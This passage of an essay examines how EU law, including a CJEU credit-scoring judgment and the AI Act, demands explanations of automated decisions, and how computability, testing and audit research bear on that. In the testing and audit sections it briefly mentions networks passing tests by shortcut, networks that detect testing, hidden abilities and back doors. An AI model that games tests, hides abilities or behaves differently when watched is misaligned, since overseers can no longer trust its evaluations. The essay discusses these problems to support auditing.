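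The Court of Justice instead ruled that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used, and the complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. It also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it arrived at the actual assessment, not just the favourable score it had sent her.

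If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. It left the national court to decide the dispute, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

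The GDPR right covers decisions that a machine makes alone, while Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on a machine's output. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may still have limited practical impact, since it applies only to high-risk systems and a similar right already exists. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the Article 86 right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under the article must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The judgment concerns only the GDPR, but it interprets that law's right to explanation much as BEUC wants courts to interpret Article 86.

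### A credit model with 100 questions

The number of possible applicants has little effect on how hard it is to give an explanation of this kind. Suppose a lender's model uses 40 yes-no fields, such as "has savings" or "has missed a payment", to approve or refuse people. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 × 10^12, possible applicants. A regulator who tested a billion a second would finish in about 18 minutes. She would then know, for example, exactly how many applicants would get a different answer if only their district changed. With 100 fields, testing every applicant at that rate would take 4 × 10^13 years.

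But if the 100-field model only adds up weights and approves anyone whose total reaches a threshold, a list of the 100 weights and the threshold explains it exactly. A regulator who knows the model works this way and can see each applicant's total doesn't need the lender's list. She can enter an applicant whose answers are all "no", then change one answer at a time. These 101 tests reveal every weight, and therefore the total for each of the 10^30 possible applicants.

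A list of 100 weights is exact, but it would probably not satisfy the Court of Justice, because an ordinary customer may not be able to tell from it why the lender refused her a loan. An explanation such as "you would have got the loan if you had never missed a payment" covers only one person, but she can understand it and perhaps contest it.

This second kind of explanation is also feasible for a model that doesn't simply add up weights. Finding the smallest change that would alter a multilayer network's decision is NP-complete, but the lender can try all 100 changes to a single field almost instantly. At a billion tests a second, it can try all of the roughly 79 million ways to change up to five fields in less than a tenth of a second, and every change to up to ten fields in under six hours. If none of these changes would have altered the decision, the lender can truthfully say so, and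 a longer list of changes would be of little use to the applicant.

A lender could still choose which explanations to give. Suppose either having savings or living at a different address would have changed the decision. The lender might mention only the savings, since a decision that depends on someone's address could suggest discrimination. A law could prevent this by requiring lenders to report every single-field change that would have reversed the decision, which would take at most 100 tests per applicant.

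### Is the AI Act impossible to satisfy?

In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) conclude that legal requirements such as transparency and the right to explanation "may be impossible to satisfy on digital hardware" in some settings. They treat an AI system as trustworthy if an algorithm can guarantee correct results, and ask when such a guarantee is possible on a Turing machine.

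Boche and colleagues prove in their first theorem that no algorithm can classify every real-number input correctly when two classes come arbitrarily close together. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose debts are less than 40% of her income and refuses everyone else. The ratio can have endless digits, so the computer receives it as a series of closer and closer approximations, each with a known margin of error, and has to decide after a finite number of them. If the ratio is exactly 40%, the computer should refuse the loan, but it can never rule out a slightly lower ratio that would qualify, so it must either wait forever or risk being wrong.

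Letting the computer report an error usually doesn't help. In this example, if "too close to call" became a third answer, the same difficulty would arise at its boundaries with the other two.

Their second theorem is about learning a neural network with real-number weights from a fixed number of examples of its inputs and outputs. For any algorithm that attempts this, there is some network whose weights it fails to recover even approximately, whichever examples it receives. So no training method can be guaranteed to find the right network in every case, even if one exists.

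Boche and colleagues also show that both problems disappear when all the numbers are whole and within fixed limits. If the lender rounds each ratio to a whole percentage between 0 and 100, there are only 101 possible inputs, and a program can store the right answer for each. For whole-number networks of a given design, an algorithm can recover any network's exact behaviour from a suitable set of examples. Such a set always exists, but ordinary training data may not be suitable.

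They also warn that rounding can change the answer. A ratio of 39.9% rounds to 40%, so the lender would refuse someone the original rule would have approved. If no algorithm can solve the original problem, no algorithm can always determine whether the rounded version gives the same result.

These results apply to real machines only in a limited way. Digital computers store numbers with finitely many digits, and credit files record debts in euros and cents. The Court of Justice asked for an explanation of the procedure actually applied, which ran on a finite machine. The theorems concern whether the machine's answer always matches an ideal rule for infinitely precise quantities, which a bank clerk could not measure either.

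Being computable is also very different from being explainable. By the first theorem, no algorithm can apply the 40% rule correctly to every real number, yet the rule takes one sentence to explain. Conversely, a table of random answers for every setting of 40 yes-no fields is computable, but nobody could give a short explanation of it. The reassuring result about rounding has limited practical value because the program it guarantees may be just a stored table, which would need about 10^30 entries for 100 yes-no fields.

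Boche and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on how one describes the problem and that their definition of trustworthiness is strict. Their work is a good reason not to legally require correct answers in every borderline case, but it doesn't show that anyone would have trouble complying with Articles 13, 53 or 86.

### Guaranteeing what a system will do

Laws that require safe behaviour are harder to satisfy than laws that require information. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators can't test neural networks as they test cars. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, Newton's laws give engineers reason to expect that it will also protect them at lower speeds. No comparable theory lets engineers infer a neural network's answers to other prompts from its answers to test prompts.

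Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests from children. A regulator writes a test in which every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help" and no safe one does. A network could pass by refusing any request containing that word, but it would then answer the request "provide instructions for building a bomb". They argue that full disclosure of the training data and the network's design would not solve this problem.

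Their conclusion that nobody can currently know whether a test, however large, indicates a network's future behaviour is too strong. If the toy passed all 3,000 tests drawn at random from its real conversations, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. This requires no theory of how the toy works. Drug trials also rely on sampling, and doctors prescribed lithium for decades without understanding how it worked. Their conclusion does hold if the regulator writes the test herself, if people start using the toy differently, or if the network can tell when someone is testing it.

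Stanovsky and colleagues also point out that even simple properties are hard to prove. Checking that a language model will start every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the prompt, is NP-complete. But a developer could guarantee this with a few lines of code that capitalise the first letter of each sentence. A duty to guarantee behaviour is reasonable where a simple filter like this can enforce it. A duty to guarantee that a toy never gives a child dangerous advice is harder to justify, because no one can define dangerous advice exactly enough to write such a filter.

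One provision of the amended AI Act may come close to requiring a guarantee. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that, from 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. If the ban meant that no prompt may ever cause a general image generator to produce such a picture, its developer couldn't show compliance by testing, because tests without failures only put an upper bound on the failure rate. Developers could comply more easily if the ban only required them to take effective precautions and fix failures when they find them.

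Stanovsky and colleagues propose requiring a person to approve a neural network's recommendations in high-risk uses. For other uses, developers would have to define the possible failures and warn users that these can't be ruled out. Human approval helps only if the person can recognise a bad recommendation. A doctor who can examine the same scan may catch the network's mistake, but an official who sees only a risk score has little information for judging whether it is right.

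### Should auditors look inside?

Other researchers doubt that seeing more of a system necessarily makes anyone more accountable. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that people can see inside a system without understanding it. A company can also publish so much that the important parts are hard to find, and what it publishes may soon be out of date because the system keeps changing. They recommended examining the people, institutions and machines together instead of only the code. In CK's case, this would include asking why a phone company needed a credit score for a €10 contract, a question that inspecting the formula could not answer.

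This is a good argument against treating disclosure as enough, but a weaker one against disclosure itself. Someone who wants to know who benefits from a credit model will still find it useful to know which data the model uses.

Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that organisations should prove they followed a fixed procedure, without necessarily publishing their code. A lender could do this as follows:

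1. Before any applications arrive, the lender publishes a short digital fingerprint of its model. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the model, but the lender can't switch to another model without the fingerprint failing to match.
2. It makes each decision by running the model on the applicant's data.
3. With each decision, it provides a cryptographic proof that the model with that fingerprint gave that answer for that data.

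These proofs, which are related to interactive proofs, show that the lender used the same model for everyone and didn't invent a rule afterwards to justify a refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had published the fingerprint of an equal-weighting formula that rated CK's credit as very good, the company could not have produced a valid proof for the bad rating. The method relies on functions that nobody knows how to reverse, so here a limit on knowledge helps the regulator. A valid proof doesn't show that the model is fair, because a lender could consistently apply a discriminatory rule. The lender can prove that its rule has a particular property, such as ignoring the applicant's sex, only if someone defines that property exactly.

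Auditors who want to discover unexpected problems need more than this. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should also be able to examine a model's weights and internal activity. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model most strongly towards a forbidden answer. She can also briefly retrain the model to see whether it has an ability that it normally doesn't show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see records of how the developer trained the model and what the developer's own tests found.

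Their argument is convincing because access can make a hopeless search easy, as it did for the safe with its back removed. Developers worry that auditors might leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by having auditors work at a secure site or use software that lets them analyse the weights without copying them. The AI Act already allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. But even full access doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find a hidden back door.

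### Secrecy and empty explanations

These limits mainly concern questions about all possible inputs. A company can still know which data it trained on, what its tests found, and whether one customer would have got a loan with a different payment history. A lender that claimed to have nothing useful to disclose because nobody can fully understand a neural network would be using the limits as an excuse for secrecy. Dun & Bradstreet seems to have had an explanation for its scoring, since it claimed that the explanation was a trade secret, not that the scoring was impossible to explain.

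The Court of Justice was right to rule out complexity as an excuse for not explaining a decision. A lender that really can't explain its model's decisions can use a simpler model. It can measure and defend any loss of accuracy, but if it appeals to complexity, the customer has nothing to contest.

If a law instead demands more than anyone can provide, companies may respond with meaningless explanations. A bank that had to explain a large network completely might produce a smooth account that nobody could check, and a language model could write one for every customer in seconds. CK had already received information that didn't match the decision about her, and she couldn't tell why from that information.

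Lawmakers can reduce this danger by requiring explanations that someone could show to be false. A lender could say "We considered your overall financial situation" after any decision. If it instead says "We would have approved you if you had had savings", a regulator can check this by running the model once with the savings field changed. By checking a random sample, the regulator could estimate how many of the lender's explanations were false. She would still have to judge whether the reasons were acceptable, since a lender might truthfully say that it would have approved an applicant at a different address.
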